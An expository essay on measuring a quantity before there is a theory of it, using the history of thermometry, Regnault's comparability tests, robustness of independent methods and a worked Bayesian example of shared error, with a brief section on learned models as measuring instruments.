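# Agreement and disagreement between measurement methods when there is no theory of what is measured

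## Measuring a quantity before there is a theory of it

People often have to measure a property before anyone has a tested theory of it. Thermometers came into use in the seventeenth century, roughly two hundred years before thermodynamics, which now defines temperature. Psychologists score personality traits with questionnaires, and developers score the abilities of AI models with tests, though neither group has an agreed theory of what it is scoring. In such cases investigators have no known true value to check an instrument against, but they can compare one *method* with another. A method is the complete process from object to number, including the instrument, the procedure and the scoring. The *target property* is the quantity or trait they are trying to measure, and it may turn out not to be a single thing.

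Temperature is the best example to start with because the story is complete and Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructed it in detail in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

### Three thermometers that disagree

A liquid thermometer is a bulb with a narrow tube, which the liquid climbs as it warms. The maker marks the level in freezing water as 0 and the level in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal steps. A column of height h therefore reads 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀), where h₀ and h₁₀₀ are the heights of the two marks. Thermometers made this way with mercury, alcohol and water agree at 0 and 100 because the maker fixed those two points. The readings in between come from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book. Each row gives the three readings in the same surroundings, in degrees Celsius.

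| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers disagree because each liquid expands differently as it warms, not because of careless workmanship. Whether a liquid expands evenly depends on which liquid is the standard. If mercury is the standard, four equal steps of 25 degrees raise the water column by 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees, so water seems to expand slowly at first and faster later. If water is the standard, mercury seems to expand unevenly, since it rises 25 degrees over the first 5 degrees of water and another 25 over the last 43. Rudnyi (2025), in *The Problem of Coordination*, makes the same observation about mercury and alcohol: when either liquid is the standard, the other's rate of expansion changes with temperature.

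### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang calls the difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement*, from the Greek word for law. It has four steps.

1. Investigators want to measure a quantity X, here temperature.
2. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, here the height of a column of liquid.
3. The inference requires a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
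4. Nobody can discover or test the form of f by experiment, because that would take values of X as well as values of Y, and the values of X are exactly what is missing.

Adding more thermometers does not remove the circularity. Let M be the height of the mercury and A the height of the alcohol, and suppose that the temperature X equals both f(M) and g(A). An experimenter can plot A against M, which is all the information the table of liquids contains. Given that plot, either function can be worked out from the other. But the readings cannot determine both, because for any strictly increasing function s, replacing f by s(f) and g by s(g) fits them equally well. Dividing the mercury tube into equal degrees means guessing that f is a straight line. The table relies on three such guesses, one for each liquid, and at most one of them can be right.

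Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century authority on thermometers, tried to avoid this circularity by mixing water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and the temperatures of other mixtures can be calculated from their proportions. De Luc then checked which thermometer liquid came closest to the calculated values. Where the calculation gave 40.0 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water only 19.2, and De Luc declared mercury nature's gift to thermometry. This is evidence for mercury, but it assumes that a given amount of water needs the same heat for every degree it rises. John Dalton rejected the assumption and argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, working from a rival account of heat, argued that they were cooler. Settling the matter would have required measuring how much heat water takes up per degree,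 which requires a thermometer one already trusts.

### Four responses

Chang distinguishes four attitudes to the choice between thermometers, and they lead to quite different readings of the same table.

According to *operationalism*, the methods don't disagree, because each measures a different quantity. Its best-known advocate was the physicist Percy Bridgman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that Bridgman reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before, at which every existing pressure gauge broke down, so he had to devise new measures for each new range. In 1927 he concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view the table shows three quantities, mercury-temperature, alcohol-temperature and water-temperature, which conflict no more than a person's height conflicts with their weight.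 Bridgman did allow one name for several operations, as a practical convenience, if their results agreed within experimental error wherever both applied. The three liquids hardly meet this condition, since they agree only at the two points where the maker set them to agree.

Operationalism has serious drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* records two standard complaints: operationalism makes every measuring operation automatically reliable, and it multiplies concepts when science needs fewer. If the first complaint is right, even a badly made thermometer could never be wrong about the quantity that it alone defines.

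Under *simple conventionalism*, any of the three liquids can be the standard, and none is a mistaken choice. If mercury is the standard, the alcohol thermometer is 6 degrees low in the middle row; if water is the standard, mercury is 24 degrees high. The physicist Ernst Mach held something close to this view. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expands most uniformly, because "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until somebody picks a fluid. But Mach did not treat everything about temperature as a choice. Rudnyi points out that Mach distinguished a body's thermal state from the number attached to it. People learned from experience that two bodies left in contact come to the same thermal state, and no convention could have made it otherwise.

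*Sophisticated conventionalism* adds the rule that scientists should adopt the standard that makes the laws of thermal physics simplest. Henri Poincaré similarly argued that a preference for simple descriptions guides how scientists judge two durations equal. On this view, the table alone is not enough to choose a scale. Someone would have to write out the laws of heat on each of the three scales and compare the results, which is difficult when those laws are still unknown. Considerations of simplicity may also conflict. Bridgman imagined a driver who computes speed from roadside milestones and the clock on the dashboard. Given special relativity, that definition removes the upper limit on the speed of material bodies, which seems natural, but it also makes the speed of light infinite, which does not.

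Tal objects that conventionalists in general overlooked how much experiment went into real choices of standard. Nineteenth-century scientists chose the expansion of air as their standard after detailed tests of how well different thermometers reproduced their own results, so the choice was more than a matter of convenience.

*Realism* holds that temperature exists whatever instruments people use and has one true value in each situation. At most one column of the table is then correct, and perhaps none is. Realists can define error as distance from the true value, and they can explain agreement between methods by saying that the methods respond to the same fact. But they face the problem of nomic measurement, because they believe there is a right column and cannot say which it is. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) defends a more cautious version. If procedures that rest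 on different theoretical assumptions arrive at the same value with growing precision, that is evidence of a stable feature of the world, even if the accepted description of the feature later proves wrong. This seems right, but it applies only where methods agree, and the table shows very little agreement.

An investigator need not choose between the four positions before starting work. Their milder forms are compatible, since people might choose a standard by convention and still pick out something real. In practice, the positions differ over whether a disagreement calls for an explanation. A strict operationalist thinks it does not, but anyone who hopes that the three liquids respond to one property has a reason to find out why their readings differ.

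### Errors, agreement and scales

Someone who weighs the same stone twenty times on one balance will get results that scatter slightly around an average. This scatter is *random error*, and averaging reduces it. *Systematic error* shifts readings in the same direction each time, so averaging does not reduce it. For example, a steel rule that has expanded in the heat gives lengths that are slightly too short every time.

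*Convergence* is agreement between different methods about the same objects, either within their stated errors or in how they rank the objects. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, the standard unit chemists use for an amount of substance. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated it from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid and Robert Millikan from the charge of the electron, and they got similar values. *Divergence* is disagreement larger than the stated errors allow. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer are each accurate to within one degree, they diverge when one reads 50 and the other 44, but not when the second reads 49.

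Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if they share a fault. Two methods are *independent* when, for a given true value, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Two mercury thermometers made from the same batch of glass are not independent, because any oddity in how the glass expands will distort both readings in the same way. A mercury thermometer and a thermocouple, which infers temperature from a voltage between two metals, are much closer to independent, provided nobody calibrated one against the other.

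*Invariant information* stays the same whichever adequate method people use, while *varying information* changes with the method. If someone measures two children's heights in inches and then in centimetres, the numbers change but their ratio stays the same. In the table of liquids, the order of the rows is invariant and the size of the steps varies.

How much we can infer from a number also depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the usual classification of scales in 1946, and three of its types are relevant here.

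| Scale | What the numbers carry | Conversions that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any function that keeps the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Order, and the relative size of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | Kelvin, length in metres |

An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Differences on the scale are still supposed to be meaningful. Two valid interval scales for the same property can differ only by a conversion of the form ax + b, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If the scales also share their 0 and their 100, then a must be 1 and b must be 0, so every reading in between must match. The readings from the three liquids do not match, so if temperature has meaningful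 intervals at all, at least two of the thermometers measure them incorrectly.

### How little theory counts as none

A theory of a quantity can be more or less developed, but people who measure the quantity always have some beliefs about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a point that goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem: nobody could interpret an instrument's readings without some minimal assumptions about the quantity, such as what changes it and how it relates to other quantities. Early makers of thermometers knew that fire warms things and that liquids generally swell when warmed. They could also put many objects in order of warmth by touch, though touch is fallible, because the same lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water and cool to one that has just been in hot water.

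A *thermoscope*, which registers differences in temperature without a numbered scale, gave a steadier ordering. People could also use it to check whether a proposed *fixed point*, an event that always happens at one temperature, really was fixed. Early proposals included melting butter, deep caves and the cellars of the Paris Observatory, according to NYU's notes on the opening chapter of Chang's *Inventing Temperature*. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject in 1776, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit even on the boiling point of water.

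A quantity may have a mathematical theory before anyone can test the theory's premises. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the superiority of air thermometers from the theory that heat is a material fluid called caloric. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the free caloric in each molecule. Laplace argued that the pressure is P = K₁ρ²c² and the temperature is T = K₂ρc², where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Substituting the second equation into the first gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. At constant pressure, the volume of the gas therefore grows in proportion to temperature, so equal increases in volume mark equal increases in temperature. Nobody could test Laplace's premises, because nobody had a way to measure the caloric in a molecule. Caloric does not exist, although his result is close to what physicists now accept for thin gases.

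Physicists lacked a tested law relating a thermometer's reading to temperature. They eventually used thermodynamics to define temperature in terms of the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, which does not depend on the properties of any liquid or gas. They also showed that the resulting scale matches that of an ideal-gas thermometer. After that, they could treat mercury's uneven expansion as a property of mercury.

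Other fields still have less developed theories of what they measure. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, argues that epistemic circularity is most threatening where theoretical understanding of the property is weak, and that psychology has extra difficulties. Two people can check the height of the same column of mercury, but they cannot both inspect the feeling that a respondent reports on a questionnaire. Intelligence and memory also draw on several abilities, so the target property may not be a single quantity.

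### The order of work

Investigators can measure a quantity without a tested law, but some steps have to come before others. They first check each method against itself, as Henri Victor Regnault did with thermometers of a single type in the 1840s, because a method that gives different results in the same situation can't be used to judge another. Next they choose methods with different weaknesses, so that the results are less likely to agree because of a shared fault, and compare them on the same objects. If the results diverge, they look for the assumption or condition responsible before averaging the results or discarding a method. They extend the measure beyond the range of the original instruments last, because the only support for readings there is how well the methods agreed where their ranges overlapped.

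## Checking that a method agrees with itself

Suppose a new kind of thermometer reads 355 degrees in a bath of hot oil, and two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 360.5 and 354. The new thermometer agrees fairly well with one mercury thermometer but not the other, so the comparison is no evidence for or against it until someone finds out why the mercury thermometers differ. Investigators therefore check whether a method agrees with itself before they compare it with anything else.

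The new thermometer is imaginary, but the two mercury readings are real ones that Regnault, a French experimental physicist, published in 1847. He required all instruments of one type to give the same reading in the same situation, a property known as *comparability*. This demands less than finding out which thermometer is correct, which earlier investigators had wanted to do. De Luc's mixing test is an example of the trouble they ran into.

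### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc published his test in 1772, using a scale on which ice melts at 0 and water boils at 80. When he mixed a weight w₁ of water at temperature t₁ with a weight w₂ at temperature t₂, he calculated the temperature of the mixture as

t = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Equal weights at 0 and 80 should therefore give 40, the midpoint of the scale. According to NYU's lecture notes, De Luc compared seven liquids at this point. Mercury came closest at 38.6, followed by olive oil at 37.8, while alcohol read only 33.7. But by this standard, even mercury did not expand uniformly. As the calculated temperature fell from 80 to 75, the mercury dropped 5.3 degrees, but between 5 and 0 it dropped only 4.6.

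The formula is correct only if water's *specific heat*, the heat that a given amount takes up per degree, is constant. In general, let c(t) be the specific heat at temperature t. The heat that the hot water loses must equal the heat that the cold water gains, so for equal weights the mixture settles at the temperature m for which

∫₀ᵐ c(t) dt = ∫ₘ⁸⁰ c(t) dt

If c is constant, m is 40. If c rises with temperature, m is above 40, as Dalton believed, and if c falls, m is below 40, as Haüy believed. De Luc's ranking of the liquids depends on which of these is true. If the mixture had been at 34 degrees, the same seven readings would have made alcohol the best liquid and mercury a poor one.

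Dalton, in *New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), restated De Luc's result in Fahrenheit, with a calculated midpoint of 122 degrees and a mercury reading of 119. He objected to the result because hot and cold water shrink by about one part in ninety when they mix. He thought that a body that shrinks can hold less heat, as when air gets hot in the barrel of an air gun, so the mixture must expel some heat and end up warmer than the true midpoint. He put the true midpoint at about 110 on the ordinary mercury scale. By that figure, mercury would still be the best of De Luc's liquids, but its error would be 12 degrees instead of 3.

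Dalton also did an experiment. He melted two ounces of ice in the equivalent of sixty ounces of water, starting at three different temperatures.

| Water at the start (°F) | After the ice melted (°F) | Heat that melted the ice, in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 200.5 | 176.5 |
| 130 | 122 | 150 |
| 50 | 45.3 | 128 |

In the first row, each of thirty parts of water cooled by 11.5 degrees, which makes 345. Warming the melted ice from 32 to 200.5 took 168.5 of that, and the remaining 176.5 went into melting it. Melting the same ice ought to take the same heat every time, yet the figures for melting are roughly in the ratio 7 to 6 to 5. Dalton concluded that 7 degrees at the top of the mercury scale correspond to as much heat as 5 at the bottom. But the experiment can't show whether water needs less heat per degree when it is hot or the upper degrees of the mercury scale are too small. Dalton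 attributed the difference to the mercury scale because he believed that water needs more heat per degree when hot.

Water's specific heat varies by only about one per cent between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was nearly right and Dalton's 110 was far off. But Dalton was justified at the time in saying that mixing hot and cold water was "of little use" for finding the true midpoint until someone settled how the specific heat varies. He credited Adair Crawford, who had studied heat before him, with recognizing that even a thermometer that always matched the calculated value might be wrong, because a change in water's specific heat could cancel the effect of uneven expansion of the mercury.

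### Regnault's comparisons

Regnault stopped trying to calculate the true temperature. He built several thermometers of one type, changed a single feature of their construction, and compared their readings. For mercury thermometers, he varied the kind of glass. NYU's notes give the following figures, in degrees Celsius, for two of the four kinds he used.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two |
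|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The last column is enough to show that mercury thermometers fail this check as a type, whether or not the air thermometer can be trusted. In the first column, mercury in ordinary glass reads slightly below the air thermometer at 200 degrees, almost exactly the same at 250, and 4 degrees above it at 350. An experimenter who compared the two only at 250 would have thought them interchangeable.

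The glass matters because it expands too, and the height of the column depends on how much more the mercury expands than its container. In Dalton's table of expansions, glass grows by about 0.25 per cent in volume between freezing and boiling, mercury by 2 per cent and gases by 37.6 per cent. Mercury therefore expands only eight times as much as glass, while air expands about 150 times as much. As a result, a small peculiarity in the glass can spoil a mercury thermometer but barely affect an air thermometer.

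The fault hardly shows below 100 degrees. *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century textbook, reports that Regnault's mercury thermometers differed by at most 0.30 degrees between 0 and 100. Makers set their instruments to agree at those two points, so a test between them is easy to pass.

An air thermometer of the kind Regnault tested keeps a fixed volume of air in a bulb and measures its pressure P. Apart from corrections, the temperature is

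t = 100 × (P − P₀) / (P₁₀₀ − P₀)

where P₀ and P₁₀₀ are the pressures at the two fixed points. Here Regnault varied the density of the air. One thermometer had a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at 0 degrees and the other 583. In six comparisons, up to about 340 degrees, the readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. At similar temperatures the two mercury thermometers were about twenty times further apart.

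Regnault also tried other gases. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide stayed within about 0.2 degrees of air, which he considered within his experimental error. Sulphur dioxide read 0.46 degrees below air at 137 degrees, 1.21 below at 195, 2.09 below at 261 and 2.95 below at 321. NYU's notes call this gas sulfuric acid, but *High Temperatures* identifies it as sulphurous acid, the old name for sulphur dioxide. It failed to match air because its rate of expansion changed with temperature. Expanding more than air would not by itself have caused a disagreement, since calibrating at the two fixed points removes any constant difference.

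Regnault settled on the air thermometer as the only instrument he could use with confidence above 100 degrees. His result was good to the precision he had. Later in the century Pierre Chappuis, working at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, compared gas thermometers much more precisely. *High Temperatures* reports that at 50 degrees, his nitrogen thermometer differed from the hydrogen one by about 0.01 degrees and from the carbon dioxide one by about 0.06. These differences were tiny but systematic, so the Bureau had to specify the gas, its starting pressure, and whether to hold its volume or its pressure constant. It chose hydrogen at constant volume.

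A defender of mercury thermometers could object that Regnault defined the type too broadly. If the type is "mercury in ordinary glass" rather than "mercury", comparing two kinds of glass no longer tests it. The objection is fair, and makers can improve many instruments by specifying them more tightly. But each recipe for glass then becomes a separate method, and someone still has to explain why thermometers made with different recipes give different readings.

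### One value in one situation

Regnault's test counts disagreement within a type of thermometer against that type because it assumes what Chang calls the *principle of single value*: a real physical property has at most one definite value in a given situation. If the oil bath has a temperature, that temperature can't be both 360.5 and 354 degrees, so at least one of the mercury thermometers is wrong.

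Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. The idea of a quantity with two values is not contradictory, since many equations have two solutions. An experiment could not easily refute the principle either, because anyone who got two readings from one bath would blame the thermometers. Chang counts the principle among the assumptions people make about what anything real must be like. He accepts that such assumptions may be false, and recommends stating them openly and trying to improve them.

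For temperature the principle seems safe. It also explains why a strict operationalist, who holds that thermometers made of the two kinds of glass measure two different things, can ignore Regnault's result. The test matters only to people who already think that mercury thermometers are supposed to measure one property.

### Fewer assumptions and a stronger verdict

De Luc and Regnault used the same general method, which Chang calls *overdetermination*. An investigator uses a set of assumptions to determine one quantity in two or more ways. Agreement between the results supports the assumptions, but disagreement counts against all of them together, so it doesn't show which is wrong. Duhem made this point about experiments in general, and De Luc's test is a clear example. When the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the calculation gave 40, the fault could lie in the thermometer, in the assumption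 of constant specific heat, or in the assumption that no heat escaped.

Regnault removed as many of these assumptions as he could, and Chang calls the result *minimalist overdetermination*. Both determinations are now thermometer readings. The experimenter must assume that the two bulbs are equally hot and that temperature has a single value, but needs no theory of heat. When two instruments of one type disagree, a supporter of that type can't defend it by proposing a different law for the specific heat of water.

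A method can pass this check and still give wrong readings. Suppose that every air thermometer reads s(T) when the true temperature is T, where s is some curve that leaves 0 and 100 unchanged. The thermometers will agree perfectly, even if s is far from a straight line. NYU's notes on the measurement of very high temperatures make the same criticism of Regnault, that he did not show that air expands in proportion to temperature. They add that his comparisons stopped at about 340 degrees. The air thermometer did turn out to be close to the truth, but that was a separate discovery, which *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits to later work on an absolute scale by James Joule and William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin.

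The test may also fail to decide between types, because several might each agree with themselves but disagree with one another. Something like this happens with mercury and alcohol between freezing and boiling. *Dissertation sur la comparaison des Thermomètres*, an eighteenth-century treatise, tabulates De Luc's results for strong alcohol and for alcohol diluted with water. The two stay within about 0.4 degrees of each other on his 80-degree scale, so alcohol agrees with itself fairly well, and mercury also does well in this range. Yet when mercury reads 40, both alcohols read near 35. This is the 6-degree gap in the table of three liquids, converted to De Luc's scale. An investigator who would accept half a degree of disagreement within a type has to pass both liquids, and so can't use the test to choose between them.

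Such a verdict also depends on which features the investigator thought to vary. Another feature to vary is the thermometer's age. The same treatise reports that Pieter van Musschenbroek found that alcohol expanded less readily in thermometers several decades old than in new ones, while Jean-Antoine Nollet found that thermometers fifteen years old still showed the same fixed points. If Musschenbroek was right, an alcohol thermometer could match another thermometer today but read differently than it did years earlier under the same conditions.

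It is also possible that every type fails. The instruments may all be too crude, or there may be no single property for them to measure, and the test doesn't show which. How often this happens depends on how much disagreement the investigator will tolerate. Gas thermometers passed easily with a limit of half a degree, but Chappuis's carbon dioxide and nitrogen thermometers would have failed as examples of one type if the limit had been a hundredth of a degree. The principle of single value doesn't set the limit, and Granados Mateo points out that there is always another feature one could vary. At some point people have to judge that the agreement is good enough for the work they want to do next.

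### Mercury inside the air thermometer

Regnault's apparatus had an apparent inconsistency. Thin tubes connected the bulb of his air thermometer to the pressure gauge, and the air in them was cooler than the air in the bulb. To correct for this, he measured the temperature of the air in the tubes with mercury thermometers, even though he had discredited that type of thermometer.

Chang gives four replies. The tubes held little air, so an error in its temperature would hardly affect the result. Mercury thermometers were not far wrong at the low temperatures of the tubes. They also agreed well with air thermometers between 0 and 100 degrees and somewhat above. Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, which he could do without justifying how he obtained them.

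The first two replies are convincing, and a rough calculation supports them. Let the tubes have volume v and temperature t, and the bulb volume V and temperature T, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. By the modern gas law, an error of δ in the tubes' temperature changes the final reading by about (v/V) × (T/t)² × δ. Suppose the tubes have a hundredth of the bulb's volume and are at a room temperature of 20°C, the bulb is at 340°C, and the mercury thermometer is off by 0.3 degrees. The final reading is then off by only about 0.013 degrees, far less than the 0.29-degree difference Regnault found between his air thermometers.

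The fourth reply would be weak on its own. The density of the air does not appear in the formula, so if both air thermometers had similar tubes and relied on similar mercury thermometers, the same mistake would shift both readings equally, and comparing them would not expose it. Regnault's procedure was sound because the mercury contributed so little to the result.

### Learned models as instruments

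Scientists now sometimes use machine learning models as instruments. The model takes in raw signals, for example from sensors, and outputs a number that people treat as a measurement. Training on past data produces the rule that connects the signals to the number, so nobody designs it. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that the usual checks on such models miss the kind of fault that Regnault looked for.

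Her requirement is called *measurement stability*. Take all the models that one training procedure could produce and that developers would accept as equally legitimate. The measurement is stable if, for any two of them, m₁ and m₂,

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The sign ≈ allows for harmless differences such as a change of units. This is close to comparability, with trained models in place of thermometers.

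Žliobaitė tested the idea on temperature, using a public set of readings from chemical air-quality sensors. She trained two simple linear models to infer the temperature from different but overlapping groups of sensors, then tested both on data from a later period. The models had similar average squared errors and similar calibration, meaning how often the true value fell inside the range a model predicted. Their performance also worsened at a similar rate when she added noise to the signals. The models were interchangeable by these standards, but the difference between their readings changed systematically in size and direction as the true temperature rose.

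For example, suppose one model reads 0.2 degrees too low at 15 degrees and 0.2 too high at 30, while the other does the reverse. Their average squared errors are identical, because squaring removes the sign. Yet the first model reads 0.4 degrees lower than the second at 15 degrees and 0.4 higher at 30. Someone who switched models halfway through a study could mistake the resulting shift in readings for a real change in temperature.

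Žliobaitė concludes that in such a case the measurement is not well defined, and that nobody is entitled to declare one model valid and the other invalid. That seems too strong for her own example, where the true temperatures were available and could show which model was closer at each point. It is more persuasive for quantities with no reference values. Her definition also does not specify how close two readings must be to count as equivalent. In her plot the models differ by at most about 0.4 degrees, not much worse than Regnault's air thermometers, though over a range of about 15 degrees instead of 340. That gap would not matter to someone deciding whether to wear a coat, but it would to someone looking for a trend of a few tenths of a degree.

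Following Regnault's example, Žliobaitė advises developers to train several versions of a model, compare their readings, and prefer a procedure whose versions agree, even if it is slightly less accurate. Testing a single version, however thoroughly, cannot replace this comparison. She acknowledges that agreement between versions does not guarantee accuracy. If the thermometer that supplied the training data read two degrees too high, every version would learn to read about two degrees too high, and they could still agree with one another.

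## Choosing independent methods and weighing their agreement

Investigators look for methods with different weaknesses. If several versions of a learned model were trained on data from the same faulty thermometer, comparing them with each other can't reveal the fault, but comparing them with an instrument that never depended on that thermometer might.

The philosopher William Wimsatt set out the reasoning behind this in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). A result is *robust* if several independent methods support it. Wimsatt advised investigators to analyse a variety of independent methods, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain where it fails.

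His argument for using several methods comes from reliability engineering. If each step in an argument has probability p of being wrong, a chain of m steps is free of error with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, while m separate one-step arguments for the same conclusion all fail with probability pᵐ. When p is 0.1, a ten-step chain has a 35 per cent chance of being free of error, and three separate one-step arguments have a 0.1 per cent chance of all failing. Both formulas hold only if the errors are independent. If there is even a 5 per cent chance that the three arguments share a false premise, the chance that all of them fail rises from 0.1 per cent to at least 5 per cent.

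Wimsatt knew this and gave an example from evolutionary biology. *Group selection* is the idea that natural selection can favour a trait because it helps whole groups survive or multiply. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that it rarely matters. But when Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions that many of the models shared. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Each assumption on its own weakened group selection in the models. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, which leaves out the stronger of the two effects.

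Both supporters and sceptics of group selection built these models, so prejudice against the idea doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blamed a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

### Different materials and independent errors

People often judge independence by looking at how methods work. An electron microscope and a light microscope rely on different physics, so it seems unlikely that both would show something that isn't there. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this *ontic independence*: the methods use different materials, assumptions or theories. They distinguish it from *conditional probabilistic independence*, which concerns the results. Let H be the claim, and E₁ and E₂ two results that each support it. The results are independent in this sense if

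P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same equation holds when H is false. This is close to the definition of independence used so far, and it doesn't require the results to be unrelated. If two methods both respond to the truth, a positive result from one should make a positive result from the other more likely.

Methods that share an overlooked step may not even be ontically independent. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Philip Fitz-James observed it with both electron and light microscopes, and in cells preserved with different chemical treatments. Most biologists now think that preparing the samples created the structure.

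A conclusion can be true even if the methods supporting it share a step. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight and the enzymes that destroyed its activity. Critics replied that all six tests used material purified in the same way, and that the chemical tests could have missed a protein content of up to 5 per cent. Avery was right about DNA, but the critics were also right that six tests on one preparation were weaker evidence than six independent tests would have been.

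Methods that work in completely different ways can still have dependent results. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder where half the suspects come from La Jolla, California. A detective finds the murderer's hair, which is blond, and blood, which is type A. The hair and blood tests share no important assumptions. The suspects divide as follows.

| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond and type A | 20% | 40% |
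| Blond only | 40% | 0% |
| Type A only | 40% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 60% |

Blond hair alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6, because 60 per cent of the La Jolla suspects are blond, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Type A blood alone does the same. But together they lower the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33, using the figures in the top row. If the detective multiplied as though the two results were independent, the answer would be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69.

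Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, and it involves two different facts about a person, not two measurements of one quantity. But something similar can happen with measurements. A mercury thermometer and a thermocouple have little in common, yet both will give too high an air temperature if left in direct sunlight.

When conditional independence holds, two supporting results are always stronger evidence than either alone. A result's *likelihood ratio* is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Supporting results have ratios greater than one, and the ratios of independent results multiply, so the product is greater than either ratio. Stegenga and Menon point out that conditional independence guarantees only some increase in support, and that experimenters often can't tell whether it holds. They allow methods to share some theory,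 which may be unavoidable. Two microscopes can both rely on well-tested optics without harm, because the problem is shared assumptions that might be false.

### What a shared error does to agreement

A simple calculation shows how much a shared error can matter. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two independent positives have a combined ratio of 16, which raises the probability of the claim to 16/17, or about 0.94.

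Now suppose there is also a 0.2 chance of a shared error that forces every method to give a positive result, whether or not the claim is true. With probability 0.8 there is no such error and the methods are independent as before. The probability that n methods are all positive is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8ⁿ if the claim is true,

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ if the claim is false.

Because the prior is 0.5, the probability of the claim is the first number divided by the sum of the two. For two positives, it is 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.232), or about 0.75. The same kind of calculation gives the probability that the shared error is present.

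| Positive results, with no negatives | Probability of the claim if no shared error is possible | Probability of the claim if a shared error is possible | Probability that the shared error is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Confidence peaks at two positives and then falls, slightly at first. Sound methods miss a true claim one time in five, so even if the claim is true, ten sound methods would all give positive results only about one time in nine. The shared error produces ten positives every time. A long run of positives therefore makes the error more likely. If the error is present, the results carry no information about the claim, so confidence returns towards the prior of 0.5.

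Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) describe the same effect in *Too good to be true*. They argue that people often assume independence in good faith without asking whether the whole system has failed, and that allowing for such a failure can make confidence fall as the evidence seems to grow. Their examples come from archaeology, legal evidence, and the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime.

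Even a small chance of shared error can make confidence fall as positive results accumulate. If the chance is 0.01 instead of 0.2, confidence peaks at 0.97 after four positives and drops to 0.92 after ten. But confidence falls only if sound methods sometimes miss a true claim. If they always detected it, confidence would keep rising towards 0.83 with a 0.2 chance of shared error. Agreement is suspicious when it is better than the methods' own error rates allow. For example, if two thermometers are each accurate only to within a degree but always match to a hundredth, somebody has probably adjusted one to fit the other.

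With the same figures, a third positive result leaves the probability at 0.75 if it comes from a method exposed to the same error, but raises it to 0.92 if it comes from an equally accurate method that the error can't affect. A negative result from an exposed method can also help, because this error always produces positives and a negative therefore rules it out. Three positives and a negative from exposed methods give a probability of 0.94, much higher than four positives would.

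### Ruling out rival explanations

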